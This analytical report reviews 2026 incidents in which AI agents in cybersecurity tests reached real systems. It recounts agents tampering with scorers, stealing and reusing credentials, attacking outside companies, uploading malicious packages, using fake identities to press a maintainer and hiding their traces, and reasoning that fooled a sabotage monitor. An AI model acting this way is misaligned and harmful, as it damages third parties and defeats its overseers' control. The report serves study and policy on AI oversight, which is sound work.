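OpenAI and the investigators emphasise different motives. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it.

The investigators' evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Analysis agents labelled every reason in each agent's chain of thought, so most agents have more than one label.

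| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the analysis picked one main reason for each agent, that reason was the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, records of an earlier attempt might contain a solution but might also show how the scorer had judged it.

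The two accounts are closer than they first appear. In its shorter public post, OpenAI calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but also says that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct string, because of what they believed about the scorer. The investigators' emphasis still seems better, because it explains why agents that already had an answer kept attacking. A worked solution could have helped them make that answer look honest, but many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

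How to prevent this behavior depends on what the agents wanted. If they only wanted answers, developers could hide the answers better, but that would leave the motive in place if the agents wanted to defeat whatever judged their work. A stricter scorer wouldn't necessarily help either, since the belief that there was one kept these agents going.

### Agents that held back

The agents often recognised that they were outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra," one wrote. Another acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and "peers [were] doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

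Some agents were exceptions. One saw another agent's activity on Hugging Face, judged it malicious and stayed out of the attack. A second held a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's servers. It decided against doing either, but kept using other stolen credentials.

In a third case, an agent found that it could send email from a system the group had taken over, and considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It first asked for consent on the board. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name on the board, the agent that objected to deceiving a person had been willing to use that person's password, since it had found and shared the exposed Hugging Face credentials.

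No agent tried to alert a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, though none looked for a way. A few raised the problem on the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority. A single report to OpenAI's staff might have ended the attack, whereas refusing to join only left it with one fewer participant.

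### Why groups of agents check less

"That's not my task" is also a familiar excuse in human groups, where people are less likely to step in if they think somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found in a study of 12 tasks that teams of models could behave less ethically than one model working alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether diffusion of responsibility could explain the difference.

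In one of their tasks, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them would cost at least $1,445 a patient, so the agents could not meet both goals.

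Teams consisted of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. With Claude Mythos Preview, a program built by a team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than one built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. On a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

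On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they discovered fewer harmful results. When they did discover one, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by comparing safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after accounting for three things: whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The advantage of a single agent over a team shrank from 0.241 to 0.039. The share of the gap that these behaviours account for is therefore

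(0.241 − 0.039) / 0.241 ≈ 84%.

This statistical association doesn't prove that less checking caused the lower scores. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours already knowing each run's outcome, which could have biased its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the association was weaker and held consistently only for Opus 4.7. The study covers no OpenAI models.

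Reviews by other agents and a group chat did not reliably solve the problem. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it. The ExploitGym agents talked a lot and had a system of vetoes, but no agent was responsible for keeping the group within its limits.

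The comparison is limited because the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had a shared assignment and failed mostly by leaving things undone, while OpenAI's agents formed their own group and attacked another company. Diffusion of responsibility could explain why no agent raised the alarm, but it explains less well why so many joined in.

As evidence that the board changed agents' conduct, Anderson points in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* to agents that cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. But Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, also cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The board may therefore have gathered agents that were ready to misbehave as much as it changed their conduct. Comparing agents randomly given access to such a board with agents given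 none would help separate the two effects.

Copies of one model also tend to respond alike to the same situation, so a failure in one may appear in many at once. Because about 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, the 700 participants' decisions to join are much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

### A rare accident or a warning

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, produced by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writing for herself and not for METR, regards it as a major warning, and possibly the last clear one before agents learn to hide such activity better. OpenAI's public post also calls the incident a "warning shot".

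The weakest part of OpenAI's interpretation is its claim that the three conditions rarely coincide. They were not independent, because impossible tasks kept agents searching, and the search led some of them to the message board. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each condition holds in one run out of ten. If the conditions are independent, all three coincide in one run out of 1,000. If an impossible task raises the chance of each of the other two to one in two, all three coincide in one run out of 40. Agents had also built a message board and reached the internet in May, during different work, and they did both again in July after OpenAI had rebuilt the service they used.

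OpenAI's claim is more plausible if it means that its customers are unlikely to see anything similar. Customers run its models with safeguards that the test lacked, and they usually don't have thousands of agents working together for days on a broken task.

Cotra compares the agents' behavior in July with the cheating that researchers documented about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own work would pass. By July, hundreds of agents were pursuing projects that outlasted any one of them. Writing in late August, she expects that another jump of this size could lead agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company, and thinks they will probably be able to do so within six months. She argues that they could then gradually gain control of the company's later models.

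The change in scale is well documented, but the next step in her argument has less support. The investigators found that the agents often tried to fool the scorer and get past automated security checks, but found only rare, weak signs that they tried to deceive people. Anderson observes that the group's aim stayed modest, since it never moved on from the cybersecurity test. For a lasting hidden deployment, agents would have to care about something beyond the end of their task and conceal it from the staff who could shut them down.

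Cotra replies that the same skills would have worked against human reviewers if the agents had used them that way. This is plausible, but the July transcripts aren't enough to confirm it or rule it out. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether these agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and even OpenAI's researchers no longer have access to the model that could help answer it.

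## Other test agents that reached real systems in 2026

If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face only because of a rare combination of conditions, other developers' tests should contain few similar break-ins. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. The six runs formed three incidents, the earliest in April. Within about a week, cases had also emerged from AISI, Meta and a US security company.

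Anthropic's agents didn't have to escape from anything, because their internet connection was open by mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation, and they may have harmed real companies because they believed it, without knowingly ignoring any limit. Anthropic favoured this explanation at first, but gave up much of it after testing it over the following weeks.

### An open connection that nobody had checked

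The agents were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests for AI developers, provided the environments. Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking were off, as is usual in these tests, but the models still had their safety training.

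The prompts also did not limit where an agent could look. The statement that there was no internet access only described the environment, so it gave the agent no guidance once it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, asks outside testers to write an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet".

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April, apparently because Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had detected the activity.

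The first search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system in January. Anthropic found it in August, when it came across another set of runs with internet access while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as severe. The known total is therefore seven runs in four incidents, though the search relied on an AI model and may have missed others.

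### What the agents took and changed

Anthropic considered the incident involving Opus 4.7 the most damaging of the three it disclosed in July. The fictional company in the exercise had nearly the same name as a real one, whose website the agent found when it couldn't complete the task. In four runs, the agent broke into the real company's systems, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, Anthropic found, the agent downloaded all the users' email addresses, collected chat histories and deleted an account, which harmed confidentiality and integrity. The attack ended when the company's system stopped responding, which would also count as harm to availability if the agent caused it.

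Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that run new software to inspect it. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database. Mythos 5 had been trying to reach its fictional target and had no information that the security company existed. The program would have run for anyone else who installed it, so PyPI's own security checks did a lot to limit the damage.

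An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 possible targets on the internet and broke into one company's system, where it downloaded files and installed a program to control the system remotely.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. It also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the settings to make it easier to enter, and read one person's private information.

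In every run, the agents were trying to get the hidden information. Anthropic found no sign that they pursued any goal beyond the exercise, worked together, or tried to hide what they had done.

### How each model responded to signs of a real target

The models behaved differently once they had evidence that their targets were real. The last column below comes from experiments that Anthropic ran afterwards.

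| Model | What it wrote about the target | What it did | What stopped it in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but within the exercise | Continued in all four runs | A message that access was forbidden |
| Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite strong evidence | Continued until the session timed out | A blunt statement that the target was real, or a fresh reminder of the task's limits |
| Research model | Simulated, then finally real | Stopped | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real, or permission to give up |
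| Early Opus 4.6 | Within the exercise | Continued until its computing budget ran out | Not studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three models it then knew about, had stopped without being prompted. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its strong claims about what the models believed, and wrote that it should not have based them solely on what Claude said it believed.

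### Separating a false belief from disregard of a limit

If a false belief caused the harm, correcting the belief should prevent it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the models partway through their transcripts, changing the evidence they saw, and counting how often they continued.

The research model comes closest to an honest mistake. It backed off every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never did when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one. But with the evidence unchanged, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns, each up to ten actions long. The stop that had looked encouraging in July was therefore probably luck. If every ten further actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If instead a model that has explained away the evidence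 once tends to do so again, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The research model had also reached its false belief in a biased way. It ran checks and deliberated at length over whether the internet was real, then concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, and the copies judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with 31% for the model during the run.

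When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at various points in the attack, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that its actions were authorized. When Anthropic asked who had given the authorization, the model acknowledged every time that its actions weren't permitted. Further evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and nearly all the remaining activity was reading. A direct message from the operator reduced that share to zero.

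Opus 4.7's false belief was about permission, and it had hardly examined that belief. Its reasoning questioned who owned the system, or whether it was allowed in, in only 1.5% of reruns. A human security tester who attacks a company without checking the contract makes a similar mistake, and most people would call it negligence.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most troubling. Anthropic reported that early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Fresh copies of the model judged 79% of the evidence from the run to be signs of a real system. Anthropic found that during the run, Mythos 5 clearly described what it saw as real in about 1% of its actions.

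Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. Anthropic reran it from just before it committed to uploading the program, with clearer signs that the system was real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. That looks much more like disregard than a mistake. When it was told bluntly that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the program by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

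Even a sincere belief that the target wasn't real wouldn't have justified the attack. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. An agent that accepts a 5% chance of harming strangers each time it attacks will harm them in about one attack in 20 if its estimates are accurate, and Mythos 5's estimate was far too low.

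Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because it had already started. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded it that it could touch only the systems its task named. The reminder stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more steps in between. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a single rule at the start might have had little effect by the end.

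These findings are limited because Anthropic made artificial edits to the transcripts, used AI models to grade most of the results, and restarted models from points where they had already done something wrong. Anthropic also found hints in the models' internal activity that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down, but considers this evidence weak. In September, Anthropic had an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's staff.

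### Why a model might take the real world for a simulation

One possible explanation for the false belief is that developers train agents largely in imitation workplaces and websites. Anthropic suspects that its models therefore tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 noted that buying a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then bought it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. It was correct, but a model that has learned to excuse such conduct in simulations becomes dangerous when it mistakes a real system for one.

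Anthropic didn't find a single root cause, and the biased reasoning didn't become more common as training went on. But Anthropic now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version on impossible tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure, but released another because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic later trained a partly finished copy of Mythos 5 on more tasks of this kind. In simulated tests, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

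An agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. When Anthropic ran its monitor for sabotage and recklessness on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. METR had thought in the spring that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, but in this case the reasoning made the monitor less effective.

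Newer models do better on reconstructions of these events, but the reason is unclear. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. A model that is good at spotting simulations could therefore score badly here and still behave well in the real world, or score well here and behave badly there.

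In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far less when it stated that it was in a test. This effect may depend on what kind of test a model thinks it is taking. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may assume its examiners want it to attack.

### An agent that invented people to approve its code

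AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave models internet access, partly so that they could download tools. AISI asked seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

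In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented online identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. Another agent left messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions.

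The threat was mainly to integrity, because everyone who used the project would have received the altered code. The maintainer refused to approve it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI ran the tests and is also the main source for this account. The government did not make the institute's staff available for comment, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

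AISI hadn't told the agents not to target outsiders, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders.

AISI calls its evidence about the agent's beliefs mixed and can't say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent tried to cover its tracks, which didn't happen in any of Anthropic's four incidents, but this doesn't show that it knew the maintainer was real. It would have had the same reason to deceive the maintainer if it thought he or she was a character in the exercise.

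Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October alongside a new report from AISI, reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated.

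### Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3

Meta's case resembles Anthropic's, but much less about it is public. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing people familiar with the matter, that a Meta model entered another company's systems and changed them during a cybersecurity test. The model was given its assignment as part of the test, which did not include the other company, so the known harm is to the integrity of that company's systems. On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed the break-in and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" that had given the model internet access, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

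Mann names the model as Muse Spark 1.1. According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry, Meta had not publicly confirmed this or the fuller account of what happened inside the other company. It is also unclear who noticed the break-in first. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta detects such behaviour and who authorizes weaker safeguards during tests. SiliconANGLE reported that Meta was still investigating in August and planned to publish more.

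The US company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a set of cybersecurity tasks. It expected the test environment to block outside access. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the model was able to reach GitHub, a site where developers share code. The model downloaded the benchmark's own files and searched them for solutions. Frontier's researchers spotted this and called it specification gaming. The model attacked no one, and the only damage was to the integrity of the test. The Next Web (2026) points out that a score obtained this way measures flaws in the sandbox rather than the model's skill.

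Frontier's chief executive took the episode as a sign that Kimi K3 lacks the internal guardrails of other models. The comparison isn't very convincing, since NIST had already described OpenAI's o3 looking up published fixes during a coding test. Kimi K3 may have done less harm than Claude or Muse Spark because the answers were somewhere it could read without breaking in.

### Faulty tests and faulty workplaces

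These incidents can reasonably be blamed on the tests. If the environments had been sealed as intended, neither Anthropic's models nor Meta's would have reached real systems. Irregular was involved in all five of those incidents, so they may count as fewer than five independent warnings. The testers had also turned off safeguards and told the models to hack. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, its generally available model of the same class, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

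Small changes to the tests might also have kept the agents from reaching real systems. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had looked for such an exit eight times. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that every task is solvable, state what is off limits and monitor runs as they happen.

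Deployed agents also meet badly configured systems. The PocketOS agent wasn't being tested when it found a token that gave far more access than its owner realised. Agents also get ordinary tasks that they can't finish, because a server is down or a password has expired. Anthropic thinks behaviour like that in its incidents is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. However, when Anthropic simulated ordinary software and data work that an agent couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

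The low rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't reassuring either, because it mostly reflects how rarely an agent had both an open connection and a task it couldn't finish. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hard task and a working connection, the rate was one in five.

In Bouke's model, the open connections made out-of-scope attempts more likely to succeed, but they don't explain why the agents made them. The set-up can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved differently in the same set-up. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. Before it knew of any of these incidents, Anthropic had also reported in its June system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal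 activity indicated that it was aware of overstepping as it did so.

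## The proposal to treat AI models as insider risks

A security department would normally review the access of an employee who overstepped as knowingly as Mythos 5 seems to have done. In June 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed that the US government apply similar procedures to models. Their memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, mainly covers models that work inside government agencies and contractors.

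### From authorized access to insider risk

The memorandum starts from a definition of insider threat the government already uses. A 2012 national policy defines it as the danger that someone will use authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The definition has two parts, access and harm, and official guidance counts harm done through carelessness or error. The argument therefore doesn't depend on a model intending anything.

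The definition covers more than misaligned goal pursuit. It would include the agent that reportedly deleted 48,000 files because it misread a folder link. Under it, a security officer at PocketOS could have acted without first determining whether the agent overrode a limit or made a mistake.

Models clearly have insider access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, now runs them on classified networks. The department's AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users, and agents that staff build on it may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Access can also include special knowledge of an organization's weaknesses. The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly uses models to look for exploitable flaws, which would give the models such knowledge.

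The memorandum's evidence of harm comes mostly from tests, including Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments. It matches the behaviour in these tests to categories in government guidance. A model that secretly reports information to outsiders could be leaking, and one that copies itself to another machine could be stealing government property. The match is sometimes poor. The memorandum classes blackmail as a possible leak, but the guidance it cites defines leaks as deliberate disclosures to the media, and a blackmailer may never disclose anything.

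The memorandum also concedes that models which misbehave in adversarial tests won't necessarily do so in deployment. The harm they could do with their access is still enough reason to monitor them, just as agencies monitor all cleared employees although only a small minority ever betray them. But the memorandum also calls the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. It offers no evidence for the two things this claim requires, that models cause harm about as often as people and are about as hard to catch.

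### Rules written for people

Most US rules on insider risk don't clearly apply to models. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that Section 951 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2017 and Defense Department Instruction 5205.16 refer to "a person", while the rules for contractors that handle classified information define an insider as "personnel". Even the 2012 policy refers to an insider's use of "her/his" access.

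The memorandum suggests that models may therefore pose a higher risk than people, who are already covered by working insider programmes. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, points out, however, that the NSA has a centre for AI security and that the Pentagon tests its AI systems. But these efforts check whether a system performs as specified or whether an outsider has breached it. An uncompromised model could pass both checks and still misuse its access.

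*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines a human insider as a person who breaks an organization's trust through conduct that could do harm, and notes that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Insider-risk procedures are harder to adapt because they were designed for people with a past, a bank account and a career to lose.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that agencies test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, then monitor it for as long as they use it. It also recommends other controls to prevent harm if a model gets past the tests and monitoring. It calls for rules on which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and procedures for containing the model, revoking its permissions and reviewing the case. Approval would then stay under government review, as a security clearance does, instead of being a one-off purchasing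 decision.

The memorandum leaves the programme to define which behaviour disqualifies a model, and this will be difficult. AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its tests, so a strict rule might leave an agency with no models to use. A programme that excused all such cheating would have disregarded a warning about GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated often in METR's tests. Withdrawing access to a model would also be a much bigger step than suspending one employee, because many thousands of people may depend on it.

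### Nadella's argument for companies

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar proposal to companies in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, an essay he posted on X on 10 October 2026. He writes that a model doesn't have to be malicious to be an insider risk, since any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He sets aside "the hard problem of alignment". Because companies can't trace a model's behaviour to its training data or internal settings, he wants them to use controls outside the model to limit what it can access and do.

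*Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Nadella's seven principles. Under these principles, companies should, among other things, keep tamper-proof records of what models do, conduct audits that don't depend on the model under review, and tell those affected when something goes wrong. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

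The two proposals give testing different roles. Under the memorandum, test results would help determine whether a model gets access. Nadella tells companies to assume every model is compromised and contain it from the start, so a good test result would add little trust. That assumption is false for an uncompromised model with a misaligned goal, but containment would still limit the damage it could do. Microsoft sells software for managing access, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

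The emergency brake works only if someone notices the problem in time to use it. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a brake would not have helped. At OpenAI, about five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the tests. A brake could have shortened that incident considerably.

### Motive, background and deterrence

Martin once headed the British government's authority on personnel security, and Mercer works at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. They compare the measures organizations use against human insiders with possible equivalents for AI. Checks on identity, criminal record and work history don't transfer directly to AI. The nearest substitutes are the developer's documentation, test results and information about the training data. Access controls, monitoring and investigations transfer much better, because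 they deal with an insider's behavior.

Motive is the part of the insider-risk framework that applies least well to AI models. Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a US military college, writes that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Without such motives, many of the usual clues are missing. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraph tests, but he was living far beyond his visible means, and his finances helped investigators catch him. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for over two decades until a Russian source supplied evidence against him. An uncompromised model has no unexplained income and no foreign handler whose files might expose it.

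Deterrence may even backfire. Martin and Mercer listed decommissioning as the equivalent of disciplinary action, and thought a model was unlikely to turn hostile just because it faced removal. Two months later, Anthropic's experiments showed that the threat of replacement alone could lead many models to blackmail, although newer Claude models pass the same test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents cheated even though they expected the scorer to catch them, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scorer worked.

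Those events also show that Martin and Mercer's comparison should include an AI equivalent for the procedures used when employees leave, which it now lacks. At OpenAI, later agents regained administrator access by using key material that earlier agents had left behind. When an agent's run ends, its operator should cancel every credential the agent held or could have copied, much as an employer collects keys from a departing employee.

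Reporting channels are more promising. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, cites an experiment in which escalation controls substantially reduced blackmail. It adds that the underlying tendency remained, so a model might still misbehave where no such controls exist. Some of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a human but concluded that they had no way to reach one. An obvious channel would have removed that reason for not reporting, though other agents thought reporting wasn't part of their task.

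Graves also notes that an agency investigating a model can pause it, copy it and partly inspect its internal activity, which it can't do with a person. Anthropic has a tool that translates some of this activity into text. In one case, the tool indicated that Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. The translation is only partial, but Graves argues that an agency able to inspect a model would find it hard to defend not doing so.

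Her idea of an insider is narrower than the memorandum's. She excludes simple wrong answers and software flaws, and focuses on systems with trusted access, some discretion and influence over what an institution believes. Her closest comparison is Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence and so could affect how the service understood the Soviet Union. An AI agent that chooses which reports an analyst reads could similarly distort the analyst's judgment without leaking or altering any documents.

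The CIA's deputy director said in April that the agency would have AI "co-workers" helping to draft key judgments within a couple of years. Graves gives no example of a model distorting intelligence in this way. If one did, the agency would have to correct the model and also find and reconsider every judgment the model had influenced. It could do that only if someone had recorded which reports the model worked on.

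### Many copies of one insider

Insider programmes mostly look for a few untrustworthy people among many trustworthy ones. If each of an agency's 1,000 employees has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of betraying it in a given year, the agency should expect one case a year. The chance of ten or more cases in the same year is about one in nine million.

If the agency instead uses 1,000 copies of a model with a shared flaw, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a situation that triggers the flaw in all of them. The average is still one case a year, but nothing happens for a long time and then all 1,000 copies fail together. Real copies are probably somewhere between these extremes. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, yet some agents refused to take part.

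The forum discussion *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes AI as combining the hard parts of insider and outsider threats. Agents need broad access to do their jobs, as employees do, and they may also outnumber the defenders, as outside attackers may.

Nadella addresses part of this problem by saying that no important outcome should depend on a single model, and that no model should check its own work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* also recommends mixing model families, because a malicious instruction that works on one may fail on another. Mixing families helps less when the fault is in the models' own goals, because models from different developers may share it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, models from several developers resorted to blackmail. A model from another supplier is probably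 a better check than a second copy of the first, but an agency shouldn't treat the two models as independent.

Copies also help investigators, who can learn something about the others by studying one. They can also put a copy through the same situation thousands of times, which would have been impossible with a human insider such as Robert Hanssen.

### Whether tests can reveal an AI insider

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* defines an "agentic insider threat" as an agent that acquires a subtly wrong goal in training, without any outside attacker. The agent passes its safety tests and behaves correctly under monitoring, but acts on that goal in new situations. According to the survey, no evaluation before deployment can detect this threat.

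The conclusion follows from the definition. If a model has a chance *p* of misbehaving in each test run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it misbehave at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. The survey's definition sets *p* to zero, so no number of runs would catch it. A clean test record therefore can't prove a model safe, which supports the memorandum's call for monitoring after deployment. But the definition is not evidence that any real model has a *p* of zero, or that tests are useless when *p* is above zero.

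Testing has a mixed record with real models. It revealed Mythos 5's recklessness, which Anthropic reported before it knew about the model's break-ins. A 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviours, though a longer or more realistic one might have found them.

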